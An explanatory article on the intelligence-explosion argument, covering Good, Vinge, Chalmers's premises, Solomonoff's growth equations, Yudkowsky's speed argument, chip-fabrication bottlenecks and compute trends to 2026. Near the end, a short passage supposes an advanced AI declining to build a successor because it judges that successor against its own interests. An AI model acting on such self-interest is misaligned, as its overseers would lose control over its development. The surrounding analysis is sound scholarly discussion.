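# The intelligence explosion and the early singularity: the case for a rapid ratchet in AI capability

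## What the argument claims

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of AI systems designs a more intelligent one. People who expect this to happen argue that designing AI is intellectual work, so AI systems able to do it would build better successors, which would do the same, and machine ability would soon far exceed human ability. Many also expect it to happen early, because they think AI good enough to start the process is close.

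The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

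Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had argued on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person was not worth building, because the usual way of producing human brains is easier. Good granted that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could reach ultraintelligence at double the cost. Much of the argument depends on that guess, because it covers the step from a machine that matches people to one that can out-design them, and Good did not derive it there.

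Good's earlier chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), describes a more concrete route. It begins with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times more would reach that of a baby, and a little more again would reach that of the baby Newton. The machine would then be educated, taught how it works, and asked to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science at that stage, meaning progress far faster than any science had ever seen. He considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling and thought it probably did not. An editor of the volume was less sure, and added a note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time.

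The philosopher David Thorstad lists the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell and the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom among the argument's serious later defenders. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016), the philosopher Neil Levy used "intelligence ratchet" for the process by which AI above a certain threshold of intelligence leads inexorably to ever more intelligent AI. He also described a "cultural ratchet", in which AI systems accumulate knowledge together, as human societies do, and improve how they accumulate it.

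### The six steps

Good's few sentences run several claims together. With the claim about timing added, the full argument has six steps:

1. AI systems will become as able as the people who design AI systems.
2. Faster machines will design still faster machines.
3. More capable machines will design still more capable machines.
4. The gains will not shrink too much from one round to the next, and the rounds will not take too long.
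5. Each gain will last, and the next round will build on it.
6. Since AI as able as human designers is near, the singularity will come early.

The argument treats speed and capability as separate steps because either could increase without the other. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls the first a speed explosion and points out that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion. A computer that runs the same program twice as fast reaches the same conclusions in half the time, and Chalmers does not count that as a gain in intelligence. He thinks the two work particularly well together, since a machine that is both faster and more intelligent than its designer would produce a better successor in less time.

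The fourth step does not follow "unquestionably," as Good claims. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more capable, that one designs a successor 5% more capable, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on, with each improvement half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, yet none is more than about 21% more capable than the first. An explosion requires gains that hold up over many rounds, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee them.

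In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Good's argument implicitly describes a repeating process, in which a first AI creates a second, which creates a third. Ord calls this recursive self-improvement. He uses the term very broadly, to include cases in which people still do almost all the work, cases in which AI does all of it, and cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out. Evidence that recursive self-improvement is under way therefore does not establish that an intelligence explosion will follow.

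### Rapid and early

"Rapid" refers to the time between human-level AI (AI at least as capable as an average human across intellectual tasks) and superintelligence (AI far beyond the most capable human), while "early" refers to a calendar date. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence, without specifying a date.

Alan Turing had already made the claim about the interval in 1951, when he wrote that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He did not say when it would start. Chalmers took a similar position in 2010. He allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He allowed decades for the stages after that, and added that "within years" would not be unreasonable.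 A person can therefore expect the transition to be far off but very fast.

A slow transition from human-level AI to superintelligence can also end sooner than a fast one, if it starts early enough. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2030, but further advances are so hard that superintelligence takes another sixty years and arrives in 2090. That is still earlier than if human-level AI arrives in 2100 and superintelligence follows twelve months later, in 2101. The date of superintelligence depends on the sum of the time to reach human-level AI and the time to get from there to superintelligence.

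The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) held both views in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware was steadily improving, and he expected that intelligence to create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". The hardware trend bears on when this process might begin, but its speed would then depend on what such entities could do. Vinge argued for a fast process by analogy with natural selection. People can simulate the world in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, and he argued that a machine running such simulations much faster still would open a comparable gap.

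A wrong forecast of when human-level AI will arrive does not undermine the claim about what would happen afterwards. In 1965, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not affect his reasoning about what such a machine would do next. Similarly, quick progress towards human-level AI makes an early start more likely but does not show what would follow.

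The two have one real connection. If AI speeds up AI research while people still do most of the work, as Ord's broad use of the term "recursive self-improvement" allows, the feedback also brings forward the arrival of human-level AI. How far depends on how much AI speeds up research before that point.

### The senses of "singularity"

Writers use "singularity" in at least three senses, which Chalmers classes as loose, core and very strict. In the loose sense, the word refers to technological change that keeps accelerating until its consequences become unpredictable. The oldest example comes from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, in *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir of his late colleague. Ulam's remark, which does not mention thinking machines, describes a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in human life. These seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the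 history of the race", after which human life could not go on as before.

Vinge first used the word "singularity" in print in a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces under *Singularity*. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a turning point that nobody can see past, just as nobody can see into the "knotted space-time" at the centre of a black hole. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains that theoretical models predict a gravitational attraction approaching infinity at that centre, where the equations stop giving useful results. Vinge meant that prediction fails in a similar way at the turning point. He believed the prospect of such intelligences already prevented science-fiction writers from extrapolating realistically to an interstellar future.

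By 1993 Vinge was distinguishing his idea from von Neumann's. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas in his own view "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". This is close to what Chalmers calls the core sense, an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one. Levy uses the term similarly, to mean the relatively rapid development of intelligence much greater than ours. The core sense is the one to test because it involves a specific mechanism that could work or fail, whereas unpredictable change could have many other causes.

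In the very strict sense of "singularity", speed and intelligence go to infinity. Mathematicians would call this a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity grows past every finite level by a fixed date. For example, suppose a quantity equals 1 divided by the number of years left until a deadline ten years away. It starts at 0.1, reaches 1 after nine years, 10 with a tenth of a year left, and 100 with a hundredth of a year left, and it passes every finite number before the deadline. A quantity that grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every year, also becomes enormous, but it is still finite on any given date.

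Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes a real capability will become infinite. Researchers who use such equations typically expect them to stop matching reality before the date when they reach infinity, because a limit whose effect was too small to notice begins to dominate. Until then, the curve could still describe a large rise well. So the objection that nothing physical can be infinite is correct, but it does not refute the claim in its core sense.

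### How developers build and run an AI system

Good imagined one machine designing another, but today's AI systems come out of a long industrial process, and AI can take over different parts of it at different times.

An AI system is built around a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and the weights store what the network has learned. In training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, compares its output with the target, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts, divides training into two main stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model,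 for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Compute, algorithms and data drive progress. Compute is the hardware and processing needed to train and run a system. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites an estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in 2025. Better algorithms make a system more capable with the same compute, and larger or cleaner datasets give the model more to learn from.

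After training, a model's weights are a file that the developer can copy onto as many chips as are available. Each human researcher, by contrast, needs decades of upbringing and education. Running a copy also takes compute, and more of it when the system reasons at length before answering. Developers also connect models to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface, which turns them into agents that can plan and carry out a task with little supervision. Ord writes the supply of AI labour as L = C × A, where C is the compute available for the work and A is how efficiently the system uses it. If A doubles, the same chips do twice the work. Ord calls growth in L alone, without any individual copy becoming more intelligent, a labour explosion.

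AI already helps with several parts of this process. Ord cites two examples of AI improving algorithms. In work from 2016, AI found better optimisation methods, the rules by which training adjusts the weights. In work from 2022, AI designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the arithmetic that takes up most of a neural network's computation, which allows existing chips to do more. AI also helps write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them step by step.

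The evidence on data is mixed. Developers increasingly use synthetic data, generated by algorithms or simulations, which reduces the human labour in post-training. They also use distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly advance the best models, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. It helps weaker systems catch up rather than making each generation better than the last.

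All of this help is possible while people still choose the goals and do much of the work. According to Ord, leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do more of the work of designing and building its successor. They could hand over the whole job only if the first of the six steps were true.

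## The speed argument: faster machines design faster machines

In the simplest version of the argument, machines improve only in speed. Chalmers quotes it from *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, published online in 1996. Yudkowsky wrote that computing speed doubles every two "subjective" years of work, meaning years as the researchers experience them. For human researchers, subjective years are the same as calendar years. But if AI systems equal to people took over the research and ran on the chips they designed, they would do twice as much work in a calendar year each time the chips doubled in speed. Their first doubling would take two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on.

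The durations form a geometric series, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which adds up to 4 years. After *n* doublings the machines are 2<sup>*n*</sup> times as fast as at the start, and 4/2<sup>*n*</sup> years remain. Ten doublings make them 1,024 times as fast and take just under four years. The eleventh takes about 17 hours and the twentieth about two minutes. Speed passes every finite level before the four years are up, so this is a finite-time singularity. (Four years is the figure if gains arrive in whole doublings. If the researchers benefited from every small improvement immediately, the limit would come after about 2.9 years.)

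The series depends on several assumptions:

- Chip progress depends on how much time researchers spend working, whatever the calendar shows.
- Every doubling needs the same two subjective years, however many doublings came before.
- A chip that is twice as fast makes the researchers running on it exactly twice as fast.
- Factories and experiments speed up along with the thinking, or take no time at all.
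- The AI researchers are as numerous as the people they replace, and as good at the job.
- No physical limit gets in the way.

Yudkowsky soon disowned the passage as a forecast. In a mailing-list reply to the economist Robin Hanson, *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He saw no justification for assuming that the doubling time stays constant forever or that AI systems have exactly human abilities. But he thought the passage was too cautious, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains in intelligence. He called it a least-case argument, meant to show that once technology can speed up the researchers, the past pace of human progress is no longer a guide to the future pace. He still expected an intelligence explosion, and in the same post he put the singularity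 between an hour and a year after the first AI with more than human scientific ability.

### Solomonoff's equations

Eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had worked out a fuller version with money in it. His model follows two quantities. One is *c*, the effective size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together. The other is *x*, the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. People spend money on AI researchers at a constant rate *R*, and two equations describe what follows:

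dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The first equation means that the community grows by however much computing power the year's spending buys. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone would double computing power per dollar every four years, which makes *A* equal to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. A community twice the size would double it every two years.

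To combine the equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = A × c × x and divide it by the first. Time drops out, leaving dx/dc = A × c / R. Integrating from the starting point gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R), and putting this back into the first equation gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term produces the explosion. In exponential growth, a community twice as large grows twice as fast. Here, doubling a large community makes it grow about four times as fast, so its size reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive *R*.

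Solomonoff set the units so that *R* = 1 means spending enough each year, at starting prices, to buy research capacity equal to the whole human community. For *R* = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 he printed times to infinity of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years. Direct integration gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4, so the errors in his figures are too small to matter. Spending has surprisingly little effect. Even *R* = 0.001 gives infinity after about 34 years. The conclusion depends far more on the second equation, under which more researchers always make computing improve proportionally faster.

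In the model, making researchers faster has the same effect as adding more of them. A thousand machines at ten times human speed add as much to *c* as ten thousand at human speed. Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the speed explosion but notes that Solomonoff also describes a "population explosion" of AI researchers. In an afterthought to the paper, Solomonoff doubted that only the total matters. Scientists have to explain things to one another in words, while the parts of one large machine could share all their information, so he expected a machine *n* times as large to be much more than *n* times as productive.

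He did not take the infinity literally, because infinities in science, he wrote, usually indicate that the equations break down as the infinity approaches. He worried about the assumption that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and for those nobody had yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". His main case began when ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 million in all, with spending of $10 million a year, which makes *R* = 0.1. He settled for the smaller claim that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the roughly 11 years before the infinity point.

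That smaller claim is still a strong one. In the model with *R* = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold. It reaches a hundredfold after 10.9 years, about six weeks before the infinity. By then a dollar has to buy about 8,700 times as much computing power as at the start, and that figure has to be doubling every fifteen days. Claiming only a hundredfold increase therefore doesn't avoid the problem Solomonoff identified, because his equations still have to hold almost to the end, through a period in which generations of hardware would follow each other within weeks.

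### Using computers and running on them

Chip engineers have long used computers that keep improving, but Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, guessed that this did little to speed up Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. He imagined Intel's engineers working with computers from 1998, or with computers from 2018 that were sealed so that the engineers could not copy the technology. He thought the doubling time might change from eighteen months to nineteen with the older computers, or to seventeen with the newer ones. He supposed that Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on its engineers' computers, so faster computers would not remove whatever was slowing the engineers down.

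One reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky, who had no inside knowledge of Intel, replied that the company would link many old computers together and accept the expense. He conceded that simulating the physics of a new chip technology might be a real obstacle.

He then changed the story so that the engineers were uploads, human minds running as software on the chips they made. Let *y* be the subjective time that has passed for them and *t* the calendar time. If chip speed grows exponentially with research time, it equals e<sup>*y*</sup> in suitable units. The engineers live at the speed of their chips, so dy/dt = e<sup>*y*</sup>. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where *C* is a constant. Speed then equals 1/(C − t), which goes to infinity at time *C*. If these engineers were given chips from six doublings ahead, their research would go 64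 times as fast. Setbacks would also take less calendar time. If progress stalled for ten years of research time, engineers thinking 1,000 times as fast as people would get past the stall in under four days.

Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". To make it work, he had to assume the uploads had robots and sensors that sped up as quickly as their minds. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the fact that computers help design computers proves little. For a strong feedback loop, faster chips must speed up whatever is currently slowest in the research.

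### Testing the premise

The halving series is based on the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. But chip companies have sustained Moore's law with a growing research workforce. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) found it plausible that Intel was adding researchers at about the pace needed to keep its growth exponential. If each doubling needs more people, each is harder than the last. The series then takes longer, but its total may still be finite. Suppose the required workforce grows by 7% a year. Each two-year doubling then takes about 14% more work than the one before, and the series adds up to about 4.7 years instead of 4. The acceleration disappears only if each doubling takes at least twice as much work as the last, because doubling the speed then at most offsets the extra work.

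A bigger problem is that chips largely stopped getting faster at step-by-step computation, which the argument depends on. A chip's clock speed, the number of cycles it completes per second, limits how quickly it can do steps that must follow one another. For decades designers raised clock speeds thanks to Dennard scaling, which MIT Technology Review describes as the tendency of transistors to use less power as they shrink. When that tendency failed in the mid-2000s, a faster clock produced more heat than a chip could shed. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that new chip factories had barely increased the speed of step-by-step computation since 2004. Manufacturers instead used the extra transistors to put more processors side by side. Leitl (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest*, had already answered Yudkowsky's claim about doubling with a similar objection, that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor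 can fetch data, was hardly rising. He expected the next jump to come from massively parallel machines.

Parallel hardware speeds up some tasks enormously and others very little. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, gives the example of adding a list of numbers. One processor needs about a million steps to add a million numbers. Enough processors working at once can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about twenty rounds. Other calculations, such as tracking three bodies that attract one another, need the result of each step before the next can begin. If a tenth of a task must be done in sequence like this, adding processors can make the whole task at most ten times as fast.

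Thinking may well be more like the sum than the three-body problem in how easily it can be split into parallel parts. Neurons fire only around a hundred times a second, so a brain can take only about a hundred successive steps in that time, with billions of cells working at once. Parallel chips could in principle run such a process much faster than a brain does. Very fast AI researchers therefore remain possible even though clock speeds have stopped rising, but the 1996 argument started from a regular doubling of speed that no longer happens.

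Physical limits leave room for a large speedup. Sandberg estimates that ordinary matter could switch about 100,000 times faster than computers do before its chemical bonds start to break. A ceiling at 100,000 times the starting speed would interrupt Yudkowsky's four-year series only about twenty minutes before its end. Chalmers similarly argues that machines could go far beyond human thinking, which is unlikely to be near the physical maximum.

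Chip manufacturing is a much earlier obstacle. A new chip takes many months to design. Making it takes further months of processing steps that have to happen in order, and a new factory takes years to build. Researchers who think faster can shorten the design work, but not the time it takes to process the silicon wafers.

Suppose the first two-year cycle consists of 1.5 years of thinking and 0.5 years of fabrication, and only the thinking time halves with each cycle. The second cycle takes 0.75 + 0.5 years, the third takes 0.375 + 0.5, and later cycles approach a minimum of half a year.

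| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Years taken if everything speeds up | Years taken if fabrication stays at six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.50 | 4.13 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.88 | 5.41 |
| 10 | 1,024 | just under 4 | about 8 |
| 20 | about 1 million | just under 4 | about 13 |

Ten doublings now take about eight years. Any fixed minimum length for a round prevents speed from growing to infinity by a finite date. With a quarter of the original cycle unable to speed up, growth is still exponential and settles at a doubling every six months, four times as frequent as before AI took over the research.

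If the researchers could also cut fabrication time by 10% each round, the rounds would again add up to a finite total, about eight years. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect some improvement. Most laboratories close overnight so that their staff can sleep, which suggests that people's thinking limits them more than their equipment does. Faster instruments don't help much while human thinking is the slowest step, but once thinking is cheap and fast, investment should move to whatever is slowest. He also gives the counterargument that telescopes and particle accelerators already run on full schedules, so astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly still be waiting for telescope time. Building better instruments also takes much longer than rewriting a program.

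Sandberg adds that the delay is partly physical, because large mechanical parts generally take longer to respond than small ones. A fast mind therefore gains most from working with small equipment close by. A chip factory contains some very small machinery, but its whole process takes a long time, as do the experiments needed to develop a new one. Fabrication time should eventually fall below six months, but it is much too optimistic to assume that it will keep halving along with thinking time.

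### What speed alone buys

Even if hardware kept getting faster, speed alone might not produce better thinking. Vinge suggested imagining a dog's mind running very fast, and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would "add up to any human insight". At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours, but the mind would still think like a dog's. Vinge added that a cleverly rewired dog's mind might be different, but then the improvement would come from the rewiring. He called a sped-up human-level mind "weakly superhuman", and thought a mind of a better kind would differ from it profoundly.

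The example is good evidence that speed can't substitute for ability, but not that speed is worthless, since the value of extra time depends on who gets it. In nine hours, a human-level researcher running a million times as fast would have a thousand years to think. Yudkowsky argues that the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because people had time to make discoveries that had to come one after another. Nobody could invent the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. Fast researchers could get through such a sequence sooner, at least where it does not depend on slow experiments.

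Yudkowsky also thinks that making researchers faster is worth more than adding researchers. Intel was spending about 17% of its sales on research, so it could have doubled its research staff, with difficulty. It did not do so to get new chips twice as fast, presumably because its best future discoveries depended on current ones. He thinks science as a whole had gained little from the great increase in the number of scientists since 1970. If he is right, Solomonoff's equations undervalue fast researchers and overvalue large numbers of ordinary ones. He admits, however, that he is judging most of these fields as an outsider.

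Chess gives a rough measure of how much skill machines gain from more computing power. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, plots the strength of chess programs since the 1980s on the Elo scale, where a player 100 points ahead should beat the other 64% of the time. Computing capacity and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially over more than thirty years, while Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line. Every 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential in odds. The author looks at the ratings rather than the odds, and treats the record as a problem for the singularity because exponential inputs produced only linear output. The chess record shows that speed can produce real skill at a task where searching further ahead helps. Whether the gain counts as large depends on the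 scale, and there is no agreed scale for skill at designing machines.

Speed helps only after the first of the six steps, because a system too weak to design chips would still fail if it ran faster.

### What "faster" means in 2025 and 2026

Language models write in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the August 2026 version of the Chinese model produces 78.1 tokens a second. That is nearly sixty words a second, about 35 times the pace of a quick typist.

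The fastest models are not the most capable. In one edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares models from many developers, Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 produced output fastest, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 led on intelligence. A more recent edition measures speed by the minutes a model takes to finish a task. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, both on their "low" settings, finish soonest, while Claude Fable 5.2 on its "max" setting is the most capable. These settings control how much a model reasons before it answers. In current systems, developers can therefore use faster hardware to give the same answer sooner, or to fit in more reasoning and give a better one.

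Developers can also use more hardware to run more copies. *Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. In October it put the doubling time for new AI computing capacity at nine months. That is much shorter than Yudkowsky's two years or Solomonoff's four, but it measures the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which rises when companies buy more chips as well as when the chips improve. The speed argument would require this doubling time to shrink, but it isn't shrinking. New capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after growing faster in 2023.

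Demand for compute may be growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that if current trends continue, a compute shortage is probably near, especially for the long tasks that agents do. That would limit how many copies of a model a developer could put to work on research. Efficiency gains raise that limit. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Better chips alone cannot explain falls of that size, so much of the gain must come from better models and better software for running them.

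AI has also started to help design chips. Since 2020, Google has used an AI method to arrange components on its own AI chips, and in 2025 its AlphaEvolve system proposed a simpler version of one of their arithmetic circuits. Part of Yudkowsky's upload story has come true, because some AI systems now run on the kind of chip they help design. But people and factories still do the rest of the work, and faster design does not help much when something else is scarce. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory into one unit, rather than the logic dies that do the calculating. A better circuit could have made each chip more useful, but it would not have increased the number of chips made that year.

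By 2013 Yudkowsky himself no longer expected Moore's law to play much of a role in an intelligence explosion. He argued that an AI system looking for the quickest improvement would rewrite its own code or spread onto existing computers, and would wait for new chips only if everything else had stalled. He compared an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that grows by 0.1% an hour, which with continual reinvestment grows more than 6,000-fold in a year. He also expected better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware, since humans did not come to dominate the planet by evolving the fastest neurons.

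## The design argument: more capable systems make more capable successors

An AI system that rewrites its own code has to be good at designing AI, and how far it improves depends on whether each new version is a better designer than the last. Good assumed that each version would be. Chalmers set out the conditions for this in an argument with three premises, which a reader can accept or reject separately.

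### The three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he pictures as being as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. Equivalence: there will be AI, before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
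3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ "before too long", meaning within the sum of the three intervals. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades.

Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. Lacking the ability does not count as a defeater, so if nobody could design AI+, the extension premise would be false. Chalmers keeps the definition narrow because a broader one would reduce the conclusion to the trivial claim that there will be a singularity unless something prevents it.

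He also measures intelligence purely by behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine could behave just like a person and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument doesn't depend on who is right, because a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

Chalmers's main argument for equivalence is that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan ahead should manage it much faster. He gave this evolutionary argument a secondary role in 2012, after Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that anyone able to consider the question will find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it almost never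 does so elsewhere. The argument from the brain avoids that problem, but it would fail if some non-physical process that no machine could copy helped to control behaviour. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

The case for extension depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. People already create human-level intelligence by having children, but they can't easily improve that method to produce geniuses. Brain simulation has a similar limitation, because even a perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the original. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system further. Today's developers use machine learning, so the extension premise looks stronger than it would if brain simulation had come first.

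The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can go on improving forever. Chalmers replied that the extension premise needs only a small improvement, from human level to slightly above it. Anyone who rejects the premise would have to claim that humans are at or near a limit, either on intelligence itself or on what people can build.

Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a step-by-step proof of amplification. The first AI+ is AI<sub>1</sub>, its creator is AI<sub>0</sub>, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. AI<sub>1</sub> is a better designer than AI<sub>0</sub>, so it can create AI<sub>2</sub>, which is at least δ more intelligent than itself. AI<sub>2</sub> can create AI<sub>3</sub> in the same way, and a long enough sequence reaches superintelligence. Chalmers expects faster hardware to shorten the later steps.

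The logic is sound, but it requires that every designer in the sequence can make a successor at least δ better than itself. Chalmers derives this premise from what he calls the proportionality thesis.

### Proportionate gains

According to the proportionality thesis, an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If one designer is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best system the other can design. The table shows what follows from the thesis for a system that starts with a score of 100, and what can happen if the thesis is false.

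| Rounds completed | Each gain is 10% | Gains of 10, 5, 2.5 points and so on | Gains of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 points and so on (10 divided by the number of the round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115 | 115 |
| 5 | 161 | 119.4 | 122.8 |
| 10 | 259 | 119.98 | 129.3 |
| 50 | about 11,700 | just under 120 | 145.0 |
| 100 | about 1.4 million | just under 120 | 151.9 |

With steady 10% gains, the score grows without limit, while halving gains never take it to 120. In the intermediate case in the last column, gains shrink slowly enough that, as Ord points out, they still add up to more than any finite total. But the score would need about 12,400 rounds to reach 200. Shrinking gains therefore do not always create a ceiling, but growth without a ceiling can still be too slow for an explosion.

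The thesis needs to hold only until systems reach superintelligence. If that means 100 times human intelligence, 49 successive 10% improvements are enough. The thesis also needs to hold for only one type of system, provided people can build the first system of that type and each system can build another. In principle, the sequence could start below human level, with a machine that is poor at most things but good at improving itself.

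Chalmers offers only a little evidence that gains would not diminish. He expects a 10% increase in the relevant abilities to lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. He argues that even among people, fairly small differences in design ability have large effects. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing comparable.

Chalmers published a possible parody of the argument, suggested by a teacher in the audience at one of his talks. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The wording is nearly the same as Good's, yet the conclusion is hard to believe. Chalmers replies that people may be unable to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better probably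 does not produce pupils who teach 10% better. The human brain would also limit the improvement. AI designers have more freedom because they can change a system's architecture and give it more hardware. Even so, the parody is a good reason not to accept an explosion merely because an activity can improve the people or machines that do it.

### Three kinds of obstacle

The argument so far treats intelligence as a single quantity. Chalmers also gives a version without that assumption, which uses two abilities, G and H. G amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at making systems with even more. H is an ability people care about, and it rises when G rises far enough. For example, G might be programming and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can build a system that exceeds them in G, then absent defeaters G will explode and H will rise with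 it.

An intelligence explosion requires a self-amplifying ability, a correlation between that ability and others that matter, and systems that use the ability. Chalmers groups the obstacles to an explosion by which of these three requirements they would block.

Structural obstacles would prevent any ability from amplifying itself. Human intelligence might be close to the maximum, though Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come near that limit. People might also be just short of the level at which designers can make something better than themselves, though he thinks our ability to program and to simulate physical systems suggests otherwise. He considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. A process of small improvements could also get stuck at a design that can be improved only by first making it worse. He thinks this is less likely when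 designs can vary in an enormous number of ways, and a designer who understands the problem can jump straight to a very different and better design.

A correlation obstacle would arise if programming ability exploded but the ability to cure diseases or settle wars did not follow. Chalmers treats this as an open question but suggests that the link may be indirect. An excellent designer of AI might be poor at medicine and still be able to design a system that is good at it.

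Some manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, are circumstances such as a disaster or a shortage of energy or money. Others involve motivation, and Chalmers thinks these are the most likely to prevent a singularity. People might choose not to build AI+, or ban it. An AI+ might itself decline to create a successor, because people designed it that way or because it saw that a successor would not serve its interests. One AI+ that strongly wanted to create greater AI+ might be enough to start the process, but if it was not the first AI+, others might be able to stop it.

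### Chalmers and his commentators

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to Chalmers. He counted about four that wholeheartedly expected a singularity, about eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected the idea outright. He thought only three of those seven dealt with his argument in detail.

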